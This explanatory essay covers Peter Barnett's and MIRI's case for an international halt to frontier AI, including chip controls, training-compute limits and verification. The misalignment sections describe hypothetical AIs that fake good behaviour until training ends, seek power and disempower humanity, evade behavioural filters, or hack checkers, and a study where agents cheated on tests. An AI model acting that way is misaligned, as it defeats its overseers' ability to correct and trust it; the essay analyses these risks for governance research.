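# Peter Barnett's case for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development

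## What Barnett proposes, and why they expect misaligned AI by default

Peter Barnett is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Barnett argues that AI companies are on course to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, and that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Barnett expects the default result to be loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity while pursuing their own goals, possibly causing extinction. Barnett therefore wants governments to build the means to stop the development of frontier AI, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art, and then to stop it.

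### From alignment research to policy

Barnett came to this position from technical work. After a master's degree in physics, they joined the first cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In December 2022 they joined MIRI to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals and constraints their makers intend. On its page *Peter Barnett*, MIRI calls them a founding researcher of its governance team. They now work there on strategy and on plans to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, according to MATS's *Peter Barnett*.

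The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 and began with technical alignment research. According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it started shifting to policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024.

Barnett's main works move from alignment to halting AI development. In the earliest, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, from January 2024, Gillen and Barnett (2024) explain why they expect current training methods to produce AI with the wrong goals. Next, in a short undated statement, probably from late 2024, Barnett urged people in AI safety to turn at once to stopping the growth of AI capabilities. The statement was posted under the name peterbarnett on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Barnett blamed past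 reluctance on deference to high-status people who avoided positions that seemed extreme, and wrote that a full plan could wait until the world was out of imminent danger.

Barnett and Aaron Scher, a colleague on the governance team, set out much of the missing plan in their May 2025 research agenda. They compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and listed about 400 open research questions. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues published a technical paper on what a halt would require, followed by a draft international agreement in November.

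### Two separate requests

The agenda contains two distinct proposals, a Halt and an Off Switch. A Halt is a coordinated, enforced global moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment, lasting as long as safety requires. Barnett and Scher think it could last decades, since researchers cannot yet identify all the technical problems they would have to solve. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world carry out a Halt when it chose to.

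The two authors accept that the political will for a Halt does not exist. For now, they ask for the Off Switch, which governments could build without committing to use it. They expect it to appeal to officials who doubt the extinction argument, because the same ability to monitor and restrict AI projects would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It could also have levels that differ in how long a stop lasts and how many activities it covers. They leave open who would control it, and mention the US Government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates.

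Barnett and Scher want the power to shut down a rogue AI system in an emergency, but they consider it insufficient. They think the science needs a long halt to mature, so an Off Switch that could only deal with emergencies would not serve its main purpose.

Most of the proposed measures would work through compute, meaning both the specialised chips used for AI and the amount of calculation done on them. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Chips are practical for governments to control because frontier training needs a great many of them, large numbers are hard to hide, and few companies make them. Any agreement would also need verification, meaning ways for each party to confirm that the others are complying. How well the arrangement holds up depends heavily on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that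 let developers reach the same capability with less compute. As methods improve, a cheater needs fewer chips, which shortens the breakout time, or how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI after deciding to break an agreement.

Such an enormous effort would make little sense if AI were likely to do what its makers wanted. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of alignment among their assumptions. They do not argue for it at length, but refer readers to earlier writing, including the 2024 report, on which the case for a Halt relies heavily.

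### The argument of the 2024 report

Misalignment here means that an AI's behaviour is well described by goals or constraints other than those its makers intended. Gillen and Barnett's claim about misalignment applies only to AI that developers build with current methods and that can carry out large-scale new science by itself. They call this "powerful AI", and it can fall well short of ASI. They did not regard the systems of 2024 as dangerous in this way, and they accept that an AI that writes fairly simple code can be both useful and safe.

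They start with the nature of large, difficult projects. Their standard examples are the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb, and a cure for cancer, on which thousands of people have already spent decades. Work on this scale has a huge number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. It requires many different skills and runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw. People can also specify it only by its outcome. Nobody can dictate the steps to a cure for cancer, as one could for baking a cake, because nobody knows them. But people can write down a test of success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

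Gillen and Barnett infer from this that a capable AI must keep some representation of the outcome and work out a route when an obstacle appears. Equipping it in advance with a response to every possible obstacle would take vastly more computation, and it would still fail at the first obstacle of a new type. An AI that has got round a hundred varied obstacles on the way to one result will probably get round the next one too. They call this behaviour "approximately consequentialist", meaning that the AI pursues outcomes, though imperfectly.

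They give the idea of an outcome goal a formal definition:

MI(actions; goal | future states) ≤ ε

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about one thing by observing another, and ε is a small number. The definition means that once an observer knows how the future turned out, they learn almost nothing more about whether the AI achieved its goal by also knowing which actions led there. In the cancer example, if a doctor can see that the patient is healthy and free of cancer cells, reading the laboratory's notebooks will not change the doctor's conclusion. To judge whether an AI followed a rule such as "always act kindly", an observer has to look at the conduct itself, and they learn little more from the final result. The authors call such rules constraints, and they expect real AI systems to have a mixture of goals and constraints. The definition concerns only what an outside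 observer can model. The authors expect the inside of a trained AI to be a mess, much as evolved brains are.

The AI must also learn as it works. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling, because no existing technique would do. An AI in their position could not have learned these methods in training. A human supervisor could decide what the AI should learn next, but would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, which would slow research to roughly human speed. If the supervisor merely approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is in effect directing its own learning. Either way, an AI that does such work quickly will end up with knowledge and skills that its developers never tested. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change between training and use a distribution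 shift.

### How training leaves goals open

Developers make today's AI by running a model, scoring its output, adjusting it and repeating, a process Gillen and Barnett call behavioural training. The score depends only on what the model does. Many different internal arrangements produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, and Gillen and Barnett describe several.

Some of these arrangements are unstable. A developer who penalises an AI for hacking the program that checks its puzzle solutions may hope to have taught it honesty. Training might instead have given the AI a false belief, such as that hacking the checker never works, and it would behave the same way until it learned otherwise. A constraint can also sit outside the part of the AI that seeks outcomes. An AI rewarded for making money and punished for theft may end up with the goal of making money, plus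 a filter that blocks actions that look like stealing. Given a longer task, it may get around the filter by hiring someone else to steal. People similarly look for ways around a fear of heights when it keeps them from something they want.

An AI's goals may also change. The authors imagine an AI that takes its goal from the puzzle description at the start of each task. This works well in short training runs, but in a long deployment the AI may come across text that merely resembles a puzzle description and adopt a new goal from it.

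Even a stable goal can be the wrong one. An AI working on a new problem will consider possible futures unlike anything in its training, and its past scores don't determine how it should rank them. Training may also leave an AI valuing useful means for their own sake. For example, an AI that runs a factory benefits from influence over the staff and may come to value power over people as an end, though this would hardly show in how it ran the factory. An AI that understands its own training may also behave well so that its developers leave its goals alone, then act on those goals once it is confident that training has ended. The scores can also be faulty, as when human raters reward flattery, in which case developers would be reinforcing the wrong behaviour from the start.

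The authors stress that one of these failures is enough to make an AI misaligned. That is logically correct, but it does not yield a probability, and they don't estimate how often each failure would occur. They also concede that an error in an AI's goal is disastrous only if the outcome that best satisfies the goal is terrible for people and the AI is able to reach it. They expect errors of that kind because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. People use the resources and can interfere, so an AI with such a goal has a reason to disempower them. The authors doubt that developers have enough control over training to aim for a goal modest enough that the AI would safely stop when it had done enough, yet ambitious enough for major science. They also expect it to be very hard to supervise such an AI closely and still get fast research out of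 it.

Gillen and Barnett are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but they think some sections of their report likely contain mistakes, and they acknowledge that a mistake could dramatically change the conclusion. Gillen has since reviewed the report and stands by its arguments, but would now put less emphasis on goals and more on the idea that an AI keeps learning, in a direction that its training largely doesn't determine.

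### Objections and replies

Readers who commented on the report questioned several of these steps. One compared science to chess. A chess program searches hard for winning moves but doesn't try to stop anyone switching it off, because it considers only moves on the board. An AI might likewise choose its output for scientific merit without considering its effects on the world. The authors agreed that the danger comes from AI that tries to affect the real world. But they replied that confining an AI to a safe, narrow domain is extremely hard once it can do science, and that even an AI whose only goal was to run certain computations might act in the world to get more chips. This reply is persuasive for laboratory science, where an AI has to plan experiments and work around shortages, but weaker for mathematics.

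Another commenter doubted that the mechanisms would arise in practice and called the idea of a constraint wrapped around a goal speculative. The authors replied with everyday examples, such as habits people wish they did not have and the urge to breathe while holding one's breath. They added that the mechanisms are reasons why training on behaviour leaves the AI underspecified, not forecasts. The everyday examples make the structure plausible, but how often training produces it in an AI is an empirical question.

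A subtler objection to the division into fixed goals and fixed constraints is that an AI's goal might refer to a concept that the AI refines over time, partly from human feedback, much as a person's idea of fairness matures. The goal could then survive large gains in knowledge, and researchers might learn to steer an AI towards it by working directly on its internal representations. Gillen and Barnett partly answer this in the report. They call their two-part model a simplification, and they consider any machinery that updates goals dangerous to the extent that its designers do not understand it. Steering through internal representations would also go beyond training on behaviour, so if it worked, it might be the sort of fundamental advance that their title allows for.

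The last main objection came from a reader who said the report seemed to assume a sudden jump from an AI that people can contain to one that nobody can resist, whereas power might shift gradually. The authors denied relying on a jump. They said a misaligned AI would at first have to comply with human control or the law, or at least appear to, while it gained skills and trust, and it would act when it could do so without consequences. This reply preserves the argument, but it also means that good conduct can never count for much against the theory, because an AI that is biding its time looks the same from outside as one that is behaving well. People who think gradual change would first bring plenty of small, visible failures have a reasonable case.

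### What the evidence of 2026 adds

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. There are no reports that the AI attempted anything like a takeover. This poses a difficulty for the 2024 report, which gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of science on the scale it describes. One commenter has concluded that the report was wrong to single out new science as the source of danger.

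The result counts against a crude version of the argument, in which any AI able to make a great discovery promptly turns on its makers, but it counts less against the version Gillen and Barnett wrote. Mathematics is the science most like chess, because the work is done on paper and others can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. An AI working on a proof has little occasion to hire people, buy equipment or get round a safety rule. Gillen and Barnett should probably not have put Fermat's Last Theorem on their list, since it fits badly with their emphasis on diverse, real-world obstacles. A long programme of experimental biology directed by an AI would be a much better test. A system that excels at proofs also need not be an ASI, which would surpass humanity in every strategic activity, and its good behaviour is weak evidence about how an ASI would behave.

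Smaller failures, such as cheating on a task, would be a different kind of evidence. If an AI agent cheated in one run out of a hundred, a thousand similar runs would include about ten instances of cheating. A research project of the size Gillen and Barnett describe would involve far more than a thousand runs.

A rate like that would support the modest part of the argument, that training leaves some behaviour developers did not want. But if some developers got the rate far lower than others, that would be evidence against the view that current methods can do nothing about such behaviour.

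Neither a high nor a low cheating rate would settle what an ASI would do. An AI that cheats on a test is taking a shortcut, which is different from pursuing a lasting goal against its makers. A low rate also can't show whether an AI has the intended goal or has a different goal and a good filter on its behavior, because both kinds of AI would pass the test. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see inside the models, or watch them in situations far from their training where they could gain much more by cheating.

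### The gap the later work tries to fill

Many companies and governments want powerful AI, so a careful developer's restraint gives no protection against a careless one. In their 2024 report, Gillen and Barnett said they knew of no way to stop careless developers without a powerful, aligned AI, for example one that would detect misaligned systems and shut them down. They said they would welcome being wrong. They asked developers to stop trying to build powerful AI through behavioural training, and to stop using any AI caught trying to break out. They expected developers to ignore the first request.

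Sixteen months later, in The Off Switch, Barnett and Scher proposed that governments stop careless developers with chip controls, inspections and treaties. None of these measures requires solving alignment first.

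## Why Barnett thinks lighter measures are not enough

Governments could respond to advanced AI in ways that are much less burdensome than a Halt. In their 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher compare the Off Switch and Halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the US government takes over domestic AI development and races to build ASI before anyone else. Under Light-Touch, which is close to the present arrangement, private companies lead and the government mostly leaves them alone. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rate each scenario on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

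| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, with no probabilities attached. They rate their own proposal, the Halt, "mid" for lock-in, the same as Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage, because whoever controls the world's AI chips could abuse that power. They also call the Halt difficult to implement, slow to deliver AI's benefits and "not a complete strategy". It would buy time, but they leave open how humanity would then build ASI safely.

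The authors also rate the scenarios somewhat unevenly in the table. They mark the national project down for the many ways it could fail, but they mention the difficulty of achieving a Halt only in their list of drawbacks. The "low" rating for war risk therefore fits a Halt that the major powers accept. The risk would be higher if a large country resisted.

### The case for each rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China would compete for it, and that no private company could protect it from Chinese spies. He also argued that a government project with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage and use the extra months for safety work. Barnett and Scher accept part of this argument, agreeing that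 a central project could impose safeguards and limit leaks, and that stopping later would involve fewer developers.

Barnett and Scher reject the plan because too much has to go right. The US would have to stay ahead, avoid war with countries that felt threatened, and keep control of AI systems that were rapidly improving their successors. It would then have to turn its technical lead into lasting power without abusing that power. An openly military project might also push China to race harder or attack American data centres, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution. They add that developers need time to notice problems as well as to solve them, so a rushed project would probably fix only the easy ones.

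The appeal of Light-Touch is that it brings economic benefits quickly, alarms China less than a military project would, and may spread power among several companies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed that society make such a world safer by speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. If defenders stayed ahead, nobody would need to give one government or company control over AI.

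Barnett and Scher reply that this works only if defence succeeds in every important field. They expect powerful models to spread eventually to terrorists, including some whom threats of retaliation would not deter, so defenders would have to block each weapon itself. Biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement that Barnett co-wrote, adds that even if engineers can eventually secure all critical computer systems, AI could become good at attacking them before that work is finished. This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but a much weaker one against defensive work, which Barnett and Scher agree could reduce some risks. Their example of a cheap measure against biological threats is monitoring DNA synthesis.

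The idea of deterrence by sabotage comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The approach is attractive because it requires little trust or cooperation, and it has precedents, including the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

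Barnett and Scher take this proposal more seriously than the other two, but are unsure how stable it would be. Each side would have to detect a dangerous project and stop it within the breakout time. That may be possible while frontier training requires huge data centres, but it would be much harder if a small amount of extra training could make an existing model dangerous. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival states in. Each attack would also teach the victim to defend itself better, and leaders might not dare to bomb a data centre in peacetime. Even if deterrence removed the military motive, countries could still rush towards ASI for economic reasons.

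Countries could remedy some of these weaknesses by letting each other monitor their AI projects, or by dismantling data centres to lengthen breakout times. Barnett and Scher point out that the result would look a lot like an Off Switch. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss multilateral verification, so the two camps differ less than they appear to in the table.

### Why nobody would win a race

The comparison depends most on the premise that an ASI would probably be misaligned whoever built it. Barnett and Scher conclude that a Chinese ASI and an American one would be about equally bad, because either would cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary*, an April 2026 restatement of the agenda, adds that even a US victory would not last, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

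An invented example illustrates the premise. Suppose a reader values an American victory with an obedient ASI at 100, a Chinese one at 20 and the loss of humanity at 0, and gives the US a 70% chance of finishing first. If ASI were certain to be obedient, the race would be worth 76 on average. With a 90% chance of misalignment, the race would be worth less than 8, and the difference between winning and losing would shrink from 80 points to 8. If the reader values a Halt at 50, because it is slow and might fail, the Halt is the better choice whenever the chance of misalignment is above about a third.

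Scher and colleagues go further and consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. With the values above, racing would score higher at a 10% risk, by 68 to 50. To share their view, a reader has to count extinction as far worse than zero on this scale. Many people would, but this is a value judgement that does not follow from the technical argument.

A reader who rejects the premise altogether can ignore the loss-of-control column. The Halt still has the best ratings in the other three, but considerations outside the table matter more. Slow progress becomes a much bigger drawback because it no longer protects against extinction. Losing the race to a dictatorship also becomes a disaster in its own right, and the table has no column for it. Someone who fears that outcome most would probably put the national project first, while someone who cares more about rapid growth and dispersed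 power might prefer Light-Touch.

Neither an ASI that obeys its owner nor one that obeys nobody would be safe. A dictator could make better use of the obedient one, so reducing the danger of misalignment increases the danger of lock-in. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a company built an aligned ASI under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

Many readers will take a position between these two, thinking that alignment is hard but that researchers might solve it within some years. For them, the serious alternatives to an open-ended Halt are plans to slow AI down later, to slow it down for a limited time, or to use AI itself to finish the alignment research.

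### Pausing later

Governments could let development continue and stop it when the danger becomes clear. They would keep the benefits of AI for longer and have better evidence when they decided. Political support might also be easier to find after a frightening incident.

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for proof may find that a company has already trained the dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to control inference, the everyday running of a finished model, as well as new training, and controlling inference requires much more intrusive monitoring. Delay would also let more chips spread around the world and give governments time to build secret data centres.

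The objection is sound, but it supports preparation more than an immediate stop. Barnett and Scher themselves would build the Off Switch first and accept that a crisis might prompt its use. Their preferred moment may be passing, which is a harder problem for them. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control the use of AI that can substantially automate AI development, among other systems, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on chips. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, now looked likely in 2027. If that is right, an agreement aimed mainly at new training would already need strengthening.

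### A slowdown with a planned end

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, proposed a middle course in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under this plan, several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence under a verified US–China agreement. They would have to publish "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that training produces and that make a model run), as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, put it in Axios' *First look*. The agreement would prohibit runaway intelligence explosions and leave about a decade for alignment research. Even so, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly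 double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Supporters of a fixed end date fear that any global halt will eventually break down and that the race will then resume at full speed. A secret project would also gain more from cheating if everyone else had stopped. Critics answered that governments could dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so a restart would take many years. A member of the 2040 plan's team replied that this might be as good as their plan or better, but was not sure.

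Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. They want a longer one available because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and leaders could end a long halt early. Their deeper objection is that AI keeps improving under the 2040 plan, so at every step someone has to judge whether the next system is safe. Barnett and Scher had already raised this problem with *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for international AI governance. They argued that an agreement cannot permit progress and forbid misaligned AI until scientists can reliably tell the two apart.

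A Halt needs the same test before anyone can safely lift it. But if the test takes longer than expected, a Halt means a longer wait for more advanced AI, whereas continued development could lead to the world losing control of AI.

Open publication is another weak point, because somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce ASI on modest hardware, which limits on large data centres would not catch. The plan is meant to reduce this risk by steering companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, and its proponents expect less of a race for ideas that nobody can keep secret. Whether that would be enough depends on how far new algorithms need huge amounts of compute, which the two sides disagree about. For the next few years, though, their demands overlap a good deal, since both need the United States and China to agree on limits and check each other's compliance.

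### Leaving alignment to AI

If AI could do alignment research much faster than people, even a short pause might be long enough. Scher and colleagues concede that using AI this way might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they would not rely on it. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve ASI alignment quickly, and building more capable ones to help would bring back the danger. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the AI systems doing the research were aligned, or that they could get honest work out of misaligned ones.

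*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for automating alignment research. In the study, teams of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to prompts that bypass safety rules. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method used about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that damaged the target model's general abilities.

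On all ten faults, the leading method improved the target model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

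In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This somewhat supports the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its work, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

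These results support automation where people can measure success. They are much weaker evidence about the failure that worries Barnett most, in which a model behaves well on every test while keeping a different goal. When Chen and colleagues let agents train against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Agents have nothing to work on when nobody has thought to measure a fault. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, did no harm, but they warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively could hide its cheating better.

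Much alignment research has no agreed measure of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing this research could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned system, even though no AI had tried to deceive them.

Alignment research could also be too slow. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days, and researchers might need many long runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

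Barnett and Scher object to continuing frontier development on the expectation that AI help will arrive in time. They do not rule out AI help during a Halt, provided people have strong reasons to trust the systems involved.

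## How a halt would be enforced and checked

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the fullest account of how a Halt would work. It puts the United States and China in charge. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which others could join later, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the agreement's numerical limits. Each of the two countries would also check compliance with its own intelligence services, since neither is likely to trust the other's assurances. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as best guesses that need further study.

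### Tracking and registering chips

New chips are the easier part to monitor, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would start at the factories and follow each chip through packaging, sale and installation. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, but Barnett and his co-authors still think monitoring production is quite feasible.

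Governments would also have to find the chips already in use. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Officials would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as data centres, to check that none had been converted into one. Smuggling makes the chips harder to count. Barnett and his co-authors think smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

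The main rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposed timetable starts with the largest clusters because they could exceed that limit the fastest.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

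For the three smaller cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could finish an illegal run. The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register everything. That looks optimistic for the smallest clusters, since the authors expect those with fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

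### Limits on training

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would examine the code and data and check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A lower ceiling of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, many of which have been published and cannot be recalled.

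The ban would apply to training runs of a size that companies have already completed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit of 10^24. People could keep using these existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limit low to leave a margin for that uncertainty and for better training methods.

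The limit on chips makes the limit on training hard to evade. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and developers typically get perhaps half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would do about 8×10^15 FLOP per second, or 2.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, and would take four years to reach the training limit. Scher and colleagues give two years, as in the table, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast.

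Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

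A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Proven violations could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. But as drafted, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, which would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, where a secret project would be most dangerous. This rule is a serious weakness, even though a refusal would raise suspicion and the other power would still have spies and satellites.

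At the rates Scher and colleagues use, a country that openly broke the agreement by seizing a registered data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Other countries would have to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it, mainly to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They mention other safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters.

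### Why the authors would restrict research

Sixteen chips are harmless only as long as training methods don't improve much. Barnett and his coauthors use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, sixteen H100s, which now take four years to train a 10^24 FLOP model, could train an equally capable one in 16 months next year and in just over five months the year after. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to look for clusters of five chips after one year and two chips after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Barnett and his coauthors consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

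Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Governments would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. Researchers could continue working on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies had roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to frontier development.

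Methods may be improving much faster than threefold a year. In a December 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI's governance team combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of performance, the team tracked how the least compute used to reach it fell over time. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

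MIRI's figure and the threefold estimate measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI looked at 2023 to 2025 and measured catch-up, meaning how efficiently later developers could match an existing result. Catch-up includes improvements in later stages of training and the help developers get from stronger models, whose output makes good training data for weaker ones. During a Halt, a cheater could use such help to approach the best existing models, but it would be much less useful for going beyond them.

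MIRI's best guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, which exaggerates the trend, but he agreed that threefold was too low. The difference matters for an agreement because a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within the 10^24 limit after about four years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but after only 18 months if it falls 20-fold.

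Small clusters may not benefit from all of this progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 study that found most measured pre-training progress came from a handful of methods whose benefit depends on the size of the run. A method that doubles efficiency in a tiny run might, in principle, multiply it a thousandfold in a huge one. If most advances are like that, someone with 16 chips gains much less than the average suggests. But some advances do help at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a technique that steadies training and already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016.

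Researchers can also discover methods on far less hardware than they need to exploit them. In a July 2025 study of the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that much without monitoring. Chip limits would therefore do little to prevent many discoveries, and the agreement would have to rely on the research ban to stop them.

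### How much of the technology exists

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded 35 possible measures by technological readiness. They rated 15 high, meaning that these face no technical obstacle. Examples include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting down chip factories and protecting whistleblowers. They rated 12 medium because these need significant effort before governments could use them. Examples include moving chips into a small number of registered data centres, protecting model weights from theft, and defining which research to prohibit.

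The other eight, rated low, have no working prototype or have important aspects that are still undefined. They include chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. The draft agreement relies on on-site inspectors to make up for some of these gaps. It estimates that secure monitoring devices inside chips would probably take another two to five years to develop. A country could start a Halt without them, but it would have to accept more foreign inspectors or switch off more chips.

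The July paper also introduces two plans that differ mainly in when governments act. Under Last-minute Wake-up, leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. They then deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of compute. By then, they might have to restrict the use and further training of existing models as well as new training runs. They would also ban research into better methods and limit the release of the most capable models. If dangerous models had already spread, or needed very little compute, governments might have to monitor consumer computers too.

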